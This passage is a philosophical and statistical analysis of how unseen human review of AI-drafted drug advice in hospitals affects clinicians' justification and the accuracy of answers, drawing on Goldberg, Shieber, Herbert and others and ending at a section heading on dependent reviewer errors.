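The comparison fits the clinician in one important respect. She cannot check most of the answers she reads, so how often she forms a false belief depends heavily on whether someone else has stopped the false ones. That person can do this without her knowing.

But an adult can have reasons for doubt, and Goldberg's answer to the defeater challenge does not entitle her to ignore them. Because no one told the clinician about the pharmacist's diligence, it would not dispel the doubt that the first hospital bulletin raised. Unlike a three-year-old, she can also ask who checks the answers. If she relies on the system for a year without asking, a critic could reasonably fault her for that.

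Orozco's proposal would presumably require more of the clinician than of the child, and perhaps more of an experienced clinician than of one in her first week. That may be the right way to decide who knows something, but it would be a bad way to decide how much protection each of them needs, because the newcomer depends most on the filter.

Guardians who live with a child also know much of what she believes. A father may discover at supper that his daughter has misunderstood her grandmother. The pharmacist improves the answers that clinicians receive, but she sees only the question and the draft, not what the clinicians go on to believe. She can check the draft against what she knows of pharmacology, but without the patient's record she cannot tell that a correct statement about the standard dose will mislead a clinician whose patient has failing kidneys.

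### Depending on people who say nothing

In 2011 Goldberg drew a distinction that suits adult users better. A person depends directly on someone whose word she takes. She depends diffusely on other members of her community who help keep her sources trustworthy but tell her nothing about the matter at hand. When the pharmacist writes a replacement answer, the clinician depends on her directly. If the pharmacist silently approves a draft instead, the dependence looks diffuse, even though she examined that answer. The clinician's dependence on the medication-safety officer, who samples answers after release, is more diffuse still.

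The distinction does not by itself settle who belongs to the process. In *Epistemically engineered environments* (2017), Goldberg offers a way to give unseen people a role without treating them as speakers. He still thinks relying on an instrument differs from relying on a person, but argues that using an instrument can involve a kind of dependence that epistemologists should recognise. People use clocks and thermometers within social practices that entitle them to expect certain things of whoever designs, makes and perhaps maintains the instruments. Goldberg says some of these practices create epistemically engineered environments.

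Goldberg applies the idea to Bertrand Russell's stopped clock. Someone glances at a clock that has stopped, and by luck it shows the right time. Philosophers usually treat this as a Gettier case, in which the person has a justified true belief but not knowledge. Goldberg suggests that if people are entitled to expect someone to check clocks for stoppage, and nobody has done so, the unmet expectation can remove the justification too. Russell's case remains a Gettier case only where no such expectation applies. Goldberg acknowledges that this makes Gettier cases of Russell's kind rarer than philosophers had supposed, and he counts that in his theory's favour.

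A clinician may have a similar entitlement. If pharmacists in her hospital have always checked drug advice before it reaches the wards, she can expect them to check the AI system's drafts too. If they stop, she may lose her justification even though nothing has changed on her screen. Someone who asks a chatbot for the same advice at home has no comparable expectation of review. But the practices surrounding AI systems are often new, and people may disagree about what a user is entitled to expect. A year of careful review might be enough to create an entitlement, or it might take a written policy. No one can apply Goldberg's notion to a particular hospital without first answering such questions.

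### Reliability in the arrangement

Shieber thinks Goldberg does not go far enough. He objects to what he calls the personalist requirement, that a hearer must be able to tell reliable testimony from unreliable, and must do so by responding to features of the individual speaker or statement. In Shieber's view, Goldberg's account of children keeps this requirement because it asks guardians to be good judges of the people who talk to the child.

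His main counterexample comes from Charles Babbage's 1832 description of the mathematical tables that Gaspard de Prony produced for the French government. One group of workers chose the formulas. A second group, made up of seven or eight capable mathematicians, turned the formulas into numbers and handed out the calculations. Between sixty and eighty others then did nothing but add and subtract. Nine-tenths of them knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than colleagues who knew more. The mathematicians could verify the results without repeating the work or even examining all of it.

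A navigator deciding whether to trust an entry in these tables would have learned little by interviewing the man who did the sum, because that man might not have known what a logarithm was. Shieber concludes that an arrangement of people can have expertise that the individuals in it lack. He adds that often nobody involved can see what makes the arrangement reliable, because each person attends to a small task and procedures change over the years for reasons nobody remembers. At the physics laboratory CERN, newcomers can run data collection because earlier staff, who may have left long ago, removed the faults and built in safeguards.

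Shieber proposes a "modest social epistemology", in which knowledge still belongs to individuals, but the process that produces a belief may include other people's actions and features of the environment, such as instruments. This is close to distributed reliabilism, and it draws attention to how an organisation divides its work. In the hospital, the relevant features would include whether drafts wait for approval or go out automatically after ten minutes, and whether the pharmacist has time to open a reference book. *Socially Distributed Cognition and the Epistemology of Testimony* extends the argument to speakers by dropping the usual requirement that each be competent and honest.

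Someone could reply that an outsider can know how often the tables are right without understanding why. Shieber accepts that this is possible but sees little reason to believe that people actually assess such track records. That may be true of most users, but if a hospital publishes an error count, a clinician who reads it learns something useful about answers she cannot evaluate herself.

Shieber argues that beliefs from these arrangements should count as warranted (roughly, well enough founded for knowledge) because the arrangements are so common that rejecting those beliefs would leave us with very little warranted belief. This is a good argument against rejecting all such arrangements, but it doesn't support any particular one, since a pharmacy where nobody reads the drafts also divides its labour. Shieber still requires the process to be reliable, so he has to treat that pharmacy differently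 from one where someone reads them, and the user may be unable to tell which kind she is dealing with.

### Two clinicians and one answer

Anna and Beth are clinicians at different hospitals that use the same AI system. On the same morning, each asks whether a patient on a blood thinner may start a particular antibiotic, and each receives the same true answer in the same words. A careful pharmacist read and approved the draft of Anna's answer, while Beth's was sent without review. Neither clinician knows anything about how her hospital handles drafts. Answers are right 99% of the time in Anna's hospital and 90% of the time in Beth's, and justification requires 95% reliability.

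An orthodox reliabilist can treat Anna and Beth as equally justified, because each read an answer on her hospital's screen and accepted it. On this view, their justification depends on how reliable such screens are across hospitals in general. The reliabilist can still say that only Anna knows the answer, because accepting what appears on the screen is locally reliable in her hospital but not in Beth's.

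Michaelian and Shieber would say that only Anna's belief is justified. On distributed reliabilism or modest social epistemology, the process behind her belief includes the review and is right 99% of the time, whereas the process behind Beth's is right 90% of the time.

Goldberg's position is the hardest to work out. His extended reliabilism counts speakers, but not mere mechanisms, as part of the process that produces a belief. If the AI system is a mechanism and the silent pharmacist is not speaking to Anna, the process lies entirely in Anna's head, and she is no better placed than Beth. His account of monitored children would include the pharmacist, but according to Shieber, Goldberg restricts it to young children and finds even that result counterintuitive. Under his work on engineered environments, the result depends on whether clinicians in both hospitals are entitled to expect a review.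 If they are, Beth's expectation is unmet and she can lose her justification. If they are not, she has no defeater of that kind, and any difference between her and Anna must have another source.

Orozco thinks the obvious comparison is between the two clinicians' skill, which may be identical. A theory based only on skill would have to treat the clinicians alike.

Anna seems better placed than Beth. If the draft had been wrong, Anna would probably have received a corrected answer, because the pharmacist catches nine wrong drafts in ten, while Beth would have received the error. The fact that the pharmacist didn't step in therefore supports Anna's belief, whether or not the two of them spoke.

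The clinician who happens to open the night's only checked draft is a harder case. According to a review of Goldberg's book *Anti-Individualism*, Goldberg denies that a hearer gains knowledge by wandering into a room full of liars and happening to ask the only reliable person there. The same reasoning would deny knowledge to the clinician, although Fricker's view points the other way. On either view, one well-checked answer gives a hospital no evidence about the next, and clinicians who cannot tell checked answers from unchecked ones have to treat both as they would treat the average answer.

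### A review on paper, a late correction and a lapse

Suppose Beth's hospital now adopts a written policy that a pharmacist must approve every draft, and the pharmacist approves them all unread. The answers are still right 90% of the time, so on distributed reliabilism Beth's justification is unchanged. On Goldberg's theory of engineered environments, she may have less justification than before, because the policy entitles her to expect a review that never happens. It sounds odd that an empty promise could leave her with less justification than no promise, but the policy may also have persuaded her to stop looking things up. Goldberg's theory accounts for the broken promise, which the unchanged error rate does not reflect.

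The pharmacist may describe her work inaccurately without lying. Shieber quotes John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who describe official accounts of procedure as "a screen between what people do and what people say they do". They think workers often do not notice the gap themselves. A hospital therefore cannot be sure that its pharmacist reviews drafts just by reading the policy or asking her.

Late corrections raise a different problem. Suppose Beth's hospital releases every draft immediately, and the medication-safety officer reads them all overnight. He finds 90 of the 100 errors and sends corrections, which the clinicians accept. By the next morning, 99% of their beliefs are true, as in Anna's hospital. A reliabilist who assesses how people sustain beliefs as well as how they form them can say that Beth's belief became justified overnight. But if she prescribed the antibiotic on the day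 she asked, she relied on a process that was right 90% of the time, and the patient may already have taken the tablet.

If the officer reads only one answer in ten, he will find about 9 of the 100 errors, and about 91% of beliefs will be true the next morning. Beth can then infer almost nothing from his silence about any particular answer. He may still do a lot of good by noticing a pattern and having the AI system changed, but that helps people who ask later.

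In the last variation, Anna's hospital circulates a notice saying that pharmacists stopped reviewing drafts on 1 March. If the notice is true, she has a defeater for any answer she has read since then, and every account discussed here can recognise it. If the notice is mistaken and the pharmacist is still reviewing drafts, Anna has the defeater anyway. She is then like Goldman's Jones, who had reason to distrust his memories although they were genuine. A three-year-old could not lose justification in this way, because she would not understand the notice.

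Anna also has to decide what to do about answers she already remembers. Those from February are unaffected, but she may not recall when she learned a given fact. She also cannot rely on discarding whatever now seems implausible. Goldberg observes, in a note to his paper on engineered environments, that a person who accepts many false statements will start to find other false claims plausible. If Anna has spent three months absorbing unreviewed answers, her sense of what is likely may have deteriorated.

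### Neither testimony nor an instrument reading

So far this report has treated the AI system sometimes as a source that tells people things and sometimes as an instrument. Freiman (2024) argues in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that conversational systems fit neither description. Theories of instruments deal with signs such as the pointer on a gauge, whereas these systems produce sentences. Theories of testimony commonly assume a speaker who has intentions, can answer for what she says, and is someone people can trust and not merely rely on. Freiman thinks AI systems satisfy none of these assumptions.

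Freiman introduces the term "AI-testimony" for outputs that meet three conditions. The output must state a proposition or allow someone to infer one. An AI system must generate it and an algorithm must deliver it, with no other human directly involved. Finally, receiving it must resemble receiving testimony from a person. A virtual assistant's reply qualifies when the assistant looks up the latest vaccination figures and composes the reply. A text message from Freiman's brother does not qualify when a phone reads it aloud, because the brother composed and sent it. Neither do the spoken instructions of a defibrillator, because they were written in advance.

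Beth's original answer fits this definition. Anna's may not, because a pharmacist decided whether to deliver it. But it is not clearly the pharmacist's testimony either, since she neither wrote it nor told Anna that she endorsed it. One could read Freiman's second condition more narrowly, so that it excludes only answers that a person wrote. Anna's answer would then count as AI-testimony, and the category would cover both reviewed and unreviewed answers. On either reading, Anna and Beth cannot classify their answers by looking at them, and they could not infer from the classification how often such answers are right.

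Freiman wants to trace responsibility for an output to the people and institutions behind the system, but he leaves the question of how they share that responsibility to future work. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis from Virginia Tech, questions whether inventing concepts of this kind helps with the important problems, such as which AI systems to rely on. It recommends modelling an AI system as a human testifier, without claiming that it is one. In the hospital, the AI system might be modelled as a junior colleague whose letters a senior pharmacist reads before they go out. This helps because people already know that a countersignature is only as good as the reading behind it. The model could mislead them if the system makes mistakes that no junior colleague would make and that the senior pharmacist is not looking for.

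### How far to defer to an answer

A clinician must also decide what to do when her own knowledge conflicts with the AI system's answer. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers two policies for dealing with a system that is an epistemic authority, meaning roughly that it is much better placed than the user to find the truth in some field. Under preemption, the system's output replaces the user's own reasons. Under the total-evidence view, which Lange defends, the user gives the output substantial weight but combines it with her other reasons.

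The argument for preemption is that if a source has a better track record than you do, you will do best by adopting its verdicts, because mixing in your own opinion can only lower your accuracy. Lange replies that no authority has considered everything, and that users of a successful but opaque system may wrongly assume it has taken their reasons into account. He also worries that a doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict has no way left to notice a mistake.

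The unseen review makes a large difference to this choice. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, and the clinician's errors are independent of those in the released answers. If the two disagree, exactly one is right. Let *r* be the share of released answers that are right and *k* the share of the clinician's own judgements that are right. The probability that the released answer is the right one is then

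*r*(1 − *k*) / [*r*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *r*)*k*].

| Clinician's own success rate | Chance that a reviewed answer is right when she disagrees (*r* = 99%) | Chance that an unreviewed answer is right when she disagrees (*r* = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 97.7% | 79.4% |
| 90% | 91.7% | 50.0% |
| 95% | 83.9% | 32.1% |

When a clinician who is right 95% of the time disagrees with an answer, she should trust the answer if someone has reviewed it and her own judgement if not. Reviewed and unreviewed answers may look identical, so if she does not know whether anyone reviewed the answer, she does not know whether to trust it over her own judgement.

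The table also shows how the two policies differ. When a reviewed answer contradicts the same clinician, she would remain 99% confident in the answer under strict preemption. On the total-evidence view, her confidence should fall to about 84%, which would give her good reason to call a specialist about a dangerous combination. For a clinician who is right only 70% of the time, the policies hardly differ.

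Lange turns the total-evidence view into a rule. The user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders if the question lies outside the system's validated field, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. When none of these conditions holds, she defers, which in practice comes close to preemption. The rule also provides little guidance on how much weight to give her own reasons when they conflict with the output.

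The conditions still help decide who should watch for what. A single clinician will rarely see enough answers to detect a recurring error, but a pharmacist who reads hundreds might. The clinician is the one who knows that her patient's kidneys are failing. Lange argues that default deference creates an epistemic case for human oversight, since someone has to notice when the default no longer applies. In the hospital, the clinician and the pharmacist have to share that job, and the clinician can do her part only if she knows what the pharmacist has covered. Lange expects few current AI systems to qualify as authorities under his conditions, though he thinks some narrow medical-imaging systems come close when they have undergone rigorous clinical validation and clinicians can question odd results.

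### "Reviewed by a human"

Hospitals could try to solve the problem by labelling each answer "reviewed by a human". A clinician who reads the label would have to decide whether a review took place and how much it improves the odds that the answer is right.

Reid would let her believe by default that a review took place, while Hume would require grounds. Goldberg suggests that someone familiar with social practices can infer that people probably follow the norms of a legitimate, continuing practice, just as she can infer that a stranger giving directions is probably reliable and a used-car salesman is not. The inference is fairly strong for a pharmacist's signature on a prescription, because the practice is old and clinicians have seen it work. It is weaker for a label on AI output, where there may be no settled norm about what counts as a review. Goldberg adds that users are entitled to expect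 to be told about any innovation that affects how they use an instrument. By that standard, a hospital that moves from reading every draft to reading a sample should tell its clinicians, even if it can word the label so that it remains true.

How much the label should raise her confidence depends on what kind of review she thinks the answer received. Suppose she assigns probability *q* to a review as good as that of Anna's pharmacist, and the remaining probability to no real review. Her confidence in a labelled answer should then be 0.99*q* + 0.90(1 − *q*). This reaches 95% when *q* is about 56%, so for many purposes she only needs to think the label is somewhat more likely than not to be honest. To reach 98%, she would need *q* to be about 89%, and even if she were certain of the review, her confidence should not exceed 99%.

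Even this calculation overstates how informative the label is. "Human" could mean a specialist or a clerk, and "reviewed" could mean a check against a reference book or a glance at the spelling. The label would apply even if the reviewer spoiled more drafts than she repaired. Without knowing more, a clinician can reasonably believe that somebody probably had a chance to stop the answer, but she can't assume a particular error rate or that the reviewer knew anything about her patient.

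A longer label might read "checked before release by a pharmacist who could not see the patient's record", and link to the number of errors found in the last 1,000 released answers. A clinician who read that could compare the number with the risk to her patient, and would know that checking the record was up to her.

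## Calculating what a reviewer adds

So far the pharmacist has never made a correct draft wrong, and her replacements for wrong drafts have always been right. Few reviewers are that good, and a reviewer's mistakes can cancel much of what she contributes. In the simplest case, four quantities are enough to calculate her net effect. The draft error rate, *e*, is the share of drafts that are wrong, and the review share, *s*, is the share of all drafts that she reviews. Among the drafts she reviews, the catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong drafts that she flags, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of correct drafts that she flags.

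Suppose a new pharmacist takes over. She flags 70% of the wrong drafts she reads and 5% of the correct ones, so *d* = 0.70 and *f* = 0.05. The AI system has not changed, so *e* = 0.10. These figures are invented, and a hospital would have to measure its own.

### Withholding the flagged drafts

Assume first that the pharmacist withholds every draft she flags and puts nothing in its place. A share 1 − *e* of all drafts is correct. She reviews a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of what she reviews, so the correct answers that reach clinicians make up (1 − *e*)(1 − *sf*) of all drafts. By the same reasoning, the wrong answers that reach clinicians make up *e*(1 − *sd*). The accuracy of the released outputs is therefore

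(1 − *e*)(1 − *sf*) / [(1 − *e*)(1 − *sf*) + *e*(1 − *sd*)].

If she reviews all 1,000 drafts, she withholds 45 of the 900 correct ones and 70 of the 100 wrong ones. Clinicians receive 855 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, so 96.6% of what they read is right. If she has time for only one draft in five, they receive 891 correct answers and 86 wrong ones, so 91.2% is right. To reach 95%, she would have to review about 78% of the drafts.

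The one-in-five figure assumes that she picks drafts at random. If the AI system could flag the fifth of its drafts that it rated least likely to be correct, and that fifth contained half of its errors, the same amount of reading would bring accuracy to 93.2%. A hospital with too few pharmacists may therefore gain more from choosing the drafts well than from asking each pharmacist to read slightly faster.

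The ratio of correct to wrong answers makes it easier to see when review helps. Without review, there are 9 correct answers for every wrong one. Review multiplies that ratio by (1 − *sf*)/(1 − *sd*), which is greater than 1 only if *d* is greater than *f*. When this pharmacist reviews everything, the ratio rises to 28.5. A reviewer who withholds 30% of drafts at random releases 630 correct answers and 70 wrong ones, so accuracy stays at 90% and 300 questions go unanswered. A reviewer can also do worse than chance, for example if she distrusts clumsy wording and the AI system is most fluent when it is wrong. If she flags 20% of the wrong drafts and 30% of the correct ones, accuracy falls to 88.7%.

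The condition that *d* exceed *f* doesn't depend on the draft error rate, so a reviewer who meets it will raise the accuracy of released answers however good the AI system is, even if she is less accurate than the system. Suppose the hospital buys a better model that is wrong only 1% of the time. Of 10,000 drafts, the pharmacist withholds 495 correct ones and 70 wrong ones, and releases 9,405 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. Her verdicts are right 94.75% of the time, compared with 99% for the model's drafts, but 99.7% of the released answers are right.

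### The cost in correct answers

With the weaker model, the review raises the accuracy of the answers released from 90% to 96.6%, but it also reduces the number of correct answers clinicians receive from 900 to 855 per 1,000 questions. A hospital that reported only the 96.6% would leave out the 115 clinicians who got no answer, 45 of whom would have had a correct one without the review. The hospital could raise the figure further by releasing only the easiest answers, so readers also need to know how many answers the system withholds.

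The number of correct drafts withheld for each error caught depends on how common errors are. The pharmacist withholds 45 correct drafts to stop 70 wrong ones with the weaker model, but 495 to stop the same number with the better model, or about seven correct drafts for every wrong one.

Whether review is worthwhile depends on what the clinician does without an answer. Suppose she telephones the specialist who is always right. As before, *c* is the burden of the call and *L* is the harm done by acting on a wrong answer. Each wrong draft that the pharmacist withholds prevents *L*, but every withheld draft, right or wrong, adds *c*. Leaving aside the pharmacist's own time, review is worthwhile only if *edL* is greater than [*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*]*c*. This means *L* must be at least 1.6 times *c* with the weaker model and about 8 times *c* with the better one. Questions about potentially fatal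 drug interactions easily meet both thresholds, but questions about mild nausea may not meet the second.

### Replacing the flagged drafts

Pharmacists do not usually leave a colleague without an answer. Suppose this one writes her own answer whenever she flags a draft, and let *r* now stand for the share of her replacements that are right. Every question then gets an answer, and the share of answers that are right is

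(1 − *e*)(1 − *sf*) + *rs*[*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*].

The first term covers the correct drafts that she leaves alone, and the second covers her correct replacements. Among the drafts she reviews, she discards a share (1 − *e*)*f* that was correct already, and her replacements have to make up for that loss. Review therefore helps only if

*r* > (1 − *e*)*f* / [*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*].

The share of drafts reviewed doesn't affect the threshold, because reading more drafts makes a gain or a loss larger but doesn't change which one it is. With the weaker model, the reviewer's replacements must be right more than 45/115, or 39%, of the time, which a competent pharmacist should manage easily. With the better model, the threshold is 495/565, or about 88%, because most of the drafts she flags were already correct. If her replacements are right 80% of the time, she improves the weaker model's results but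 makes the better model's worse.

| Per 10,000 questions, all drafts reviewed | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Accuracy of released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no review | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Weaker model, flagged drafts withheld | 8,550 | 300 | 1,150 | 96.6% |
| Weaker model, flagged drafts replaced | 9,470 | 530 | 0 | 94.7% |
| Better model, no review | 9,900 | 100 | 0 | 99.0% |
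| Better model, flagged drafts withheld | 9,405 | 30 | 565 | 99.7% |
| Better model, flagged drafts replaced | 9,857 | 143 | 0 | 98.6% |

With these rates, her replacements stop helping once fewer than about 1.8% of drafts are wrong. This can happen even if she stays just as careful, if the hospital installs a better model and keeps the old procedure.

Holding *r* at 80% for both models favors the pharmacist. If the questions have yes-or-no answers, replacing a draft means reversing it, so her replacement is right exactly when the draft was wrong. With the weaker model, only 70 of the 115 drafts she flags are wrong, so *r* is 61% and accuracy rises from 90% to 92.5%. With the better model, *r* drops to 12% and accuracy falls from 99% to under 95%. *r* can be higher for open questions, since a pharmacist who wrongly doubts a draft may look the matter up and arrive at the same answer in different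 words. But *r* is still likely to fall as the model improves, because in a larger share of the drafts she flags, she will have misunderstood something, not the model.

The table also shows that, for both models, released answers are more accurate when the pharmacist withholds than when the pharmacist replaces. With the weaker model, replacing gives clinicians 920 more right answers in 10,000 and 230 more wrong ones. If a clinician who gets no answer can call the specialist, a replacement is better than silence only when its expected harm, (1 − *r*)*L*, is less than the harm of a call, *c*. At *r* = 80%, a wrong answer must do less than five times the harm of a call. For a potentially fatal combination, the pharmacist should flag the draft and tell the clinician to call the specialist.

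### Herbert's redundancy challenge

Even a review that raises accuracy may be unnecessary if the source was already accurate enough. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, uses this point against philosophers who say that hearers must monitor speakers to gain knowledge from them. His targets include Goldberg and Fricker, whose *Against Gullibility* rejects the idea that a hearer may believe a statement "just on the ground that it has been asserted". Goldberg describes a woman called Polyanna who thinks the best of everyone and would believe a speaker even if she had good reason not to. He holds that her beliefs are unjustified, even when there is no reason for doubt.

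Herbert replies that a reliabilist cannot say this about Polyanna if most of what people tell her is true. He thinks this condition is usually met because there is a social norm of telling the truth. People who break it risk resentment and disapproval, and many would feel guilty even if nobody found out. He compares accepting testimony to drawing from a jar of 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones. Someone wearing a blindfold will tend to pick red, as will someone who examines each marble first, so she doesn't need to look if all she wants is a tendency to pick red. Similarly, a hearer who just understands and accepts what people say already has a process that usually produces true beliefs. Herbert concludes that anyone who thinks monitoring is necessary for knowledge must appeal to something besides reliability, such as rationality or intellectual virtue.

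The norm makes speakers honest, but honest speakers can be mistaken, as Herbert acknowledges. A jar with few lies might still contain many errors, especially on a technical subject. His challenge applies only where the share of *true* statements is high, and a norm of honesty does not guarantee that.

### What lie detection adds to the argument

Herbert supports the challenge with research on how well people detect lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without special aids or training. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, so their catch rate, in the terms used for the pharmacist, was 47% and their false-alarm rate was 39%. Graham concludes in *Deception detection research* that such research refutes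 the popular belief that liars give themselves away through observable cues.

People did better on truths than on lies because they tend to judge that a speaker is telling the truth. Their overall score therefore depends on the share of statements that are true. Herbert describes an experiment in which Timothy Levine and colleagues tested this. Two students recorded six true statements and six false ones, and the researchers deleted some of them to make sequences that were 75%, 50% or 25% true. Judges' accuracy rose with the share of true statements. Typical studies use equal numbers of truths and lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the implications of this design using Bond and DePaulo's data.

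Michaelian had already argued from this research, in *In defence of gullibility* (2010), that monitoring is no more reliable than blind trust, by which he means accepting what a speaker says unless one already has a reason for doubt. Herbert does not need so strong a claim. He allows that monitoring may be reliable outside the laboratory, but argues that this could be true only where most speakers are honest, and that blind trust would be reliable there too.

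If Bond and DePaulo's averages stayed the same in other settings, the average judge would correctly classify 57.5% of statements where 75% are true, while somebody who believed everything would be right 75% of the time. The judge's accuracy would be at most 61%, even if nobody lied.

However, these figures are based on the assumption that a hearer who rejects a statement believes its opposite, which is like a reviewer replacing a draft. A hearer can also suspend judgement, which is like a reviewer withholding a draft. Suppose she hears 1,000 statements, of which 900 are true, and accepts 549 true ones and 53 false ones. If she forms no belief about the others, 91.2% of her beliefs are true, slightly more than the 90% she would get by accepting everything. If she believes the opposite of every statement she rejects, only 59.6% of her beliefs are true. People of average skill at detecting lies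 can thus make their beliefs slightly more reliable by suspending judgement, but this hearer gives up 351 truths to avoid 47 falsehoods, which most people would not think worthwhile.

### Is more reliable better, or required?

Herbert grants for the sake of argument that monitoring makes belief more reliable, even if belief without it is reliable enough, but argues that this would make monitoring preferable rather than necessary. For example, Fatima asks Katya what she had for dinner three nights ago, and Katya says pasta. Fatima would run less risk of error if she also checked the journal where Katya records her meals. But if Katya remembers correctly, Fatima surely learns the answer from her without the journal.

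One could make the most reliable process available necessary for a belief to be justified, not just preferable. Herbert objects that if every available process is bad, this rule would justify beliefs from one that is right 5% of the time, as long as the others are right 3% of the time. Adding a minimum standard of reliability removes that problem but leaves another. If everyone could buy spectacles that made their visual beliefs more accurate than ordinary sight does, people who did not wear them would no longer know what was in front of them, even though their eyes worked as well as ever. Herbert thinks this is plainly wrong and returns to Goldman's view that a process only has to be reliable enough.

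He seems right about this. If a clinician's own service is good enough, she should not lose knowledge because a service across town has better review. But how a hospital should run its service is a separate question from whether its clinicians have knowledge, so it can agree that the spectacles are not necessary for knowledge and still buy them for its surgeons.

### From hearers to reviewers

How far the challenge applies to the pharmacist depends on the accuracy the hospital requires. If it requires 90%, the weaker model's drafts meet the requirement before anyone reads them, so review is redundant as a way of meeting it, just as looking is redundant for someone who wants 90% of her marbles to be red. If it requires 95%, the drafts fall short, but the new pharmacist gets them above 95% by withholding the ones she flags. Herbert's argument doesn't show that her review is redundant in this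 case, because its premise is that the source is already reliable enough.

Some range of sources must therefore be too unreliable to trust unchecked but reliable enough to trust after a check. For someone of average skill at detecting lies, this range is tiny, which is why the challenge is so effective against hearers who rely on a speaker's manner. The table gives the lowest share of true statements, or correct drafts, at which the accepted answers meet each threshold. Both columns assume that the person checking suspends judgement or withholds the draft when in doubt.

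| Accuracy required | Average lie detector | New pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.7% | 74.0% |
| 95% | 94.3% | 85.7% |

When the requirement is 95%, the lie detector can bring a source up to it only if the source is already right between 94.3% and 95% of the time. The pharmacist can do so for any source between 85.7% and 95%. The AI system is right 90% of the time, which is within the pharmacist's range but well below the lie detector's.

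The pharmacist's figures are assumptions, but there is reason to expect a reviewer to do better than people trying to detect lies. The experiments tested judgements based on cues such as tone of voice and fidgeting, and Herbert accepts that they may show nothing about how well people check a statement against what they already know. A pharmacist is looking for mistakes rather than lies, and she can consult a reference book. She may still be poor at checking fluent, plausible prose, so a hospital cannot assume that her catch rate is high.

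The reasons for expecting a high share of true statements also change. An AI system does not fear resentment, so the norm of truth-telling cannot keep its drafts accurate in the way it keeps people honest. Dan Sperber and colleagues argue that hearers' vigilance plays a crucial role in making human communication reliable, and Michaelian disputes this in *The evolution of testimony*. Whoever is right about people, a pharmacist who catches a wrong draft does not make the next one more likely to be right unless somebody uses her corrections to improve the model. The hospital has to measure the draft error rate by checking drafts against correct answers.

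Even at the 90% threshold, the hospital should be slow to call the review redundant. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 questions concern dangerous combinations, and the AI system gets 30 of those and 70 of the other 900 wrong. Its drafts are right 90% of the time overall but only 70% on the questions that matter most. If the pharmacist withholds the drafts she flags, the answers she releases about dangerous combinations are right about 88% of the time. Her review is therefore necessary for these questions but not enough by itself.

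### Is a pipeline only as reliable as its weakest check?

Many organisations pass drafts through several checks, some of them automatic. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey AI systems that carry out scientific research, nearly all of which have a person approve a hypothesis, some code or a manuscript. They write that a pipeline can automate every earlier step and "still inherit the reliability of its weakest verification stage". If that were generally true, a hospital would have to remove or repair every weak check before it could benefit from a strong one.

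The claim fails for checks in series, where a draft reaches the clinician only if it passes every check. Suppose the hospital installs software that compares each draft with a database before the pharmacist sees it. This weak check flags 20% of wrong drafts and 1% of correct ones, and alone it would raise accuracy from 90% to 91.8%. If the pharmacist then catches 70% of the errors the software missed and keeps her usual false-alarm rate, 24 wrong answers and about 846 correct ones reach clinicians. Accuracy is then 97.2%, which is higher than either check achieves alone.

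The pharmacist may catch fewer than 70% of the remaining errors, because two checks can tend to miss the same ones. If the software caught only errors that she would have caught anyway, 30 wrong answers would still be released, the same number as with the pharmacist alone. As long as nobody becomes careless because another check exists, checks in series never release more wrong answers than the strongest of them would alone.

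*VReAct* (2026) describes a system for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Eleven automatic checks examine the agent's plan and seven examine its answer. Most are simple, such as whether an answer exists. The less expensive checks run first, so that the system uses an AI judge only when they cannot settle the matter. A test for blank answers cannot catch a wrong dose, but it does not make a later check any less able to catch one.

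A weak check may also find errors that a stronger one misses. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) argues that a process cannot detect many of the defects it creates, and that the system finds them only when it examines the result by an independent route. One of its examples is a spreadsheet formula that gives a different result from the one its text suggests. A check that recalculates the sheet might have a low catch rate overall but be the only one that can find this kind of error.

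Weak checks do some harm, because their false alarms add up. If eighteen checks each wrongly flagged 1% of correct drafts, and did so independently, together they would withhold about 16.5% of the correct drafts. A check that flags correct drafts more often than wrong ones also lowers accuracy. If the reviewer who distrusts clumsy wording reads everything the pharmacist has passed, accuracy falls from 96.6% to 96.1%, which is still far above the 88.7% that this reviewer would produce alone.

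The claim is closer to the truth when different checks cover different parts of an answer. Ding and colleagues themselves describe a system's trustworthiness as a profile across its separate claims. When an AI system runs a telescope, later observations may confirm its choice of target while nothing checks its interpretation of the data. A drug answer might be right about the interaction 99% of the time, the usual dose 99% of the time, and the adjustment for failing kidneys, which nobody checks, 80% of the time. If these errors are independent, the whole answer is right only 78.4% of the time. It can't be right more often than its weakest part, and errors in the other parts lower the figure further.

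If a check cannot detect errors in its own part of the work, a strong check elsewhere cannot make up for it. Ding and colleagues report an experiment in which people gave feedback to an AI coding agent after seeing only the output of its programs. The agent never fully succeeded at a task. Many bugs could produce the same visible fault, so the reviewers could not tell what had gone wrong. The agent began making progress again when the feedback also drew on the code.

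The order of the checks matters if the last person can rewrite what the others have passed. If that person rewrites everything, and their own answers are right 80% of the time, the pipeline will also be right 80% of the time, whether the earlier checks were more or less reliable than that.

Ding and colleagues worry most about a person who approves results without testing them. In the hospital, a pharmacist who passes every draft unread does not lower accuracy, which stays at the software's 91.8%. The harm is that clinicians who assume she has read the drafts may believe the answers are 97.2% accurate.

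## Testing whether reviewers miss the same errors

The hospital now hires a second pharmacist, who also reads every draft. Like the first, she misses 30% of the wrong drafts. If 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, the first pharmacist misses 30, and if the second misses 30% of those, 9 get past both. But 30% is her average over all wrong drafts, and she may miss a larger share of the 30 that her colleague missed. The errors in those drafts may be unusually hard to spot, or she may read them less carefully because she knows that a colleague has passed them. In either case, the two pharmacists' misses are dependent, meaning that they fall on the same drafts more often than they would by chance.

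### Five levels of dependence

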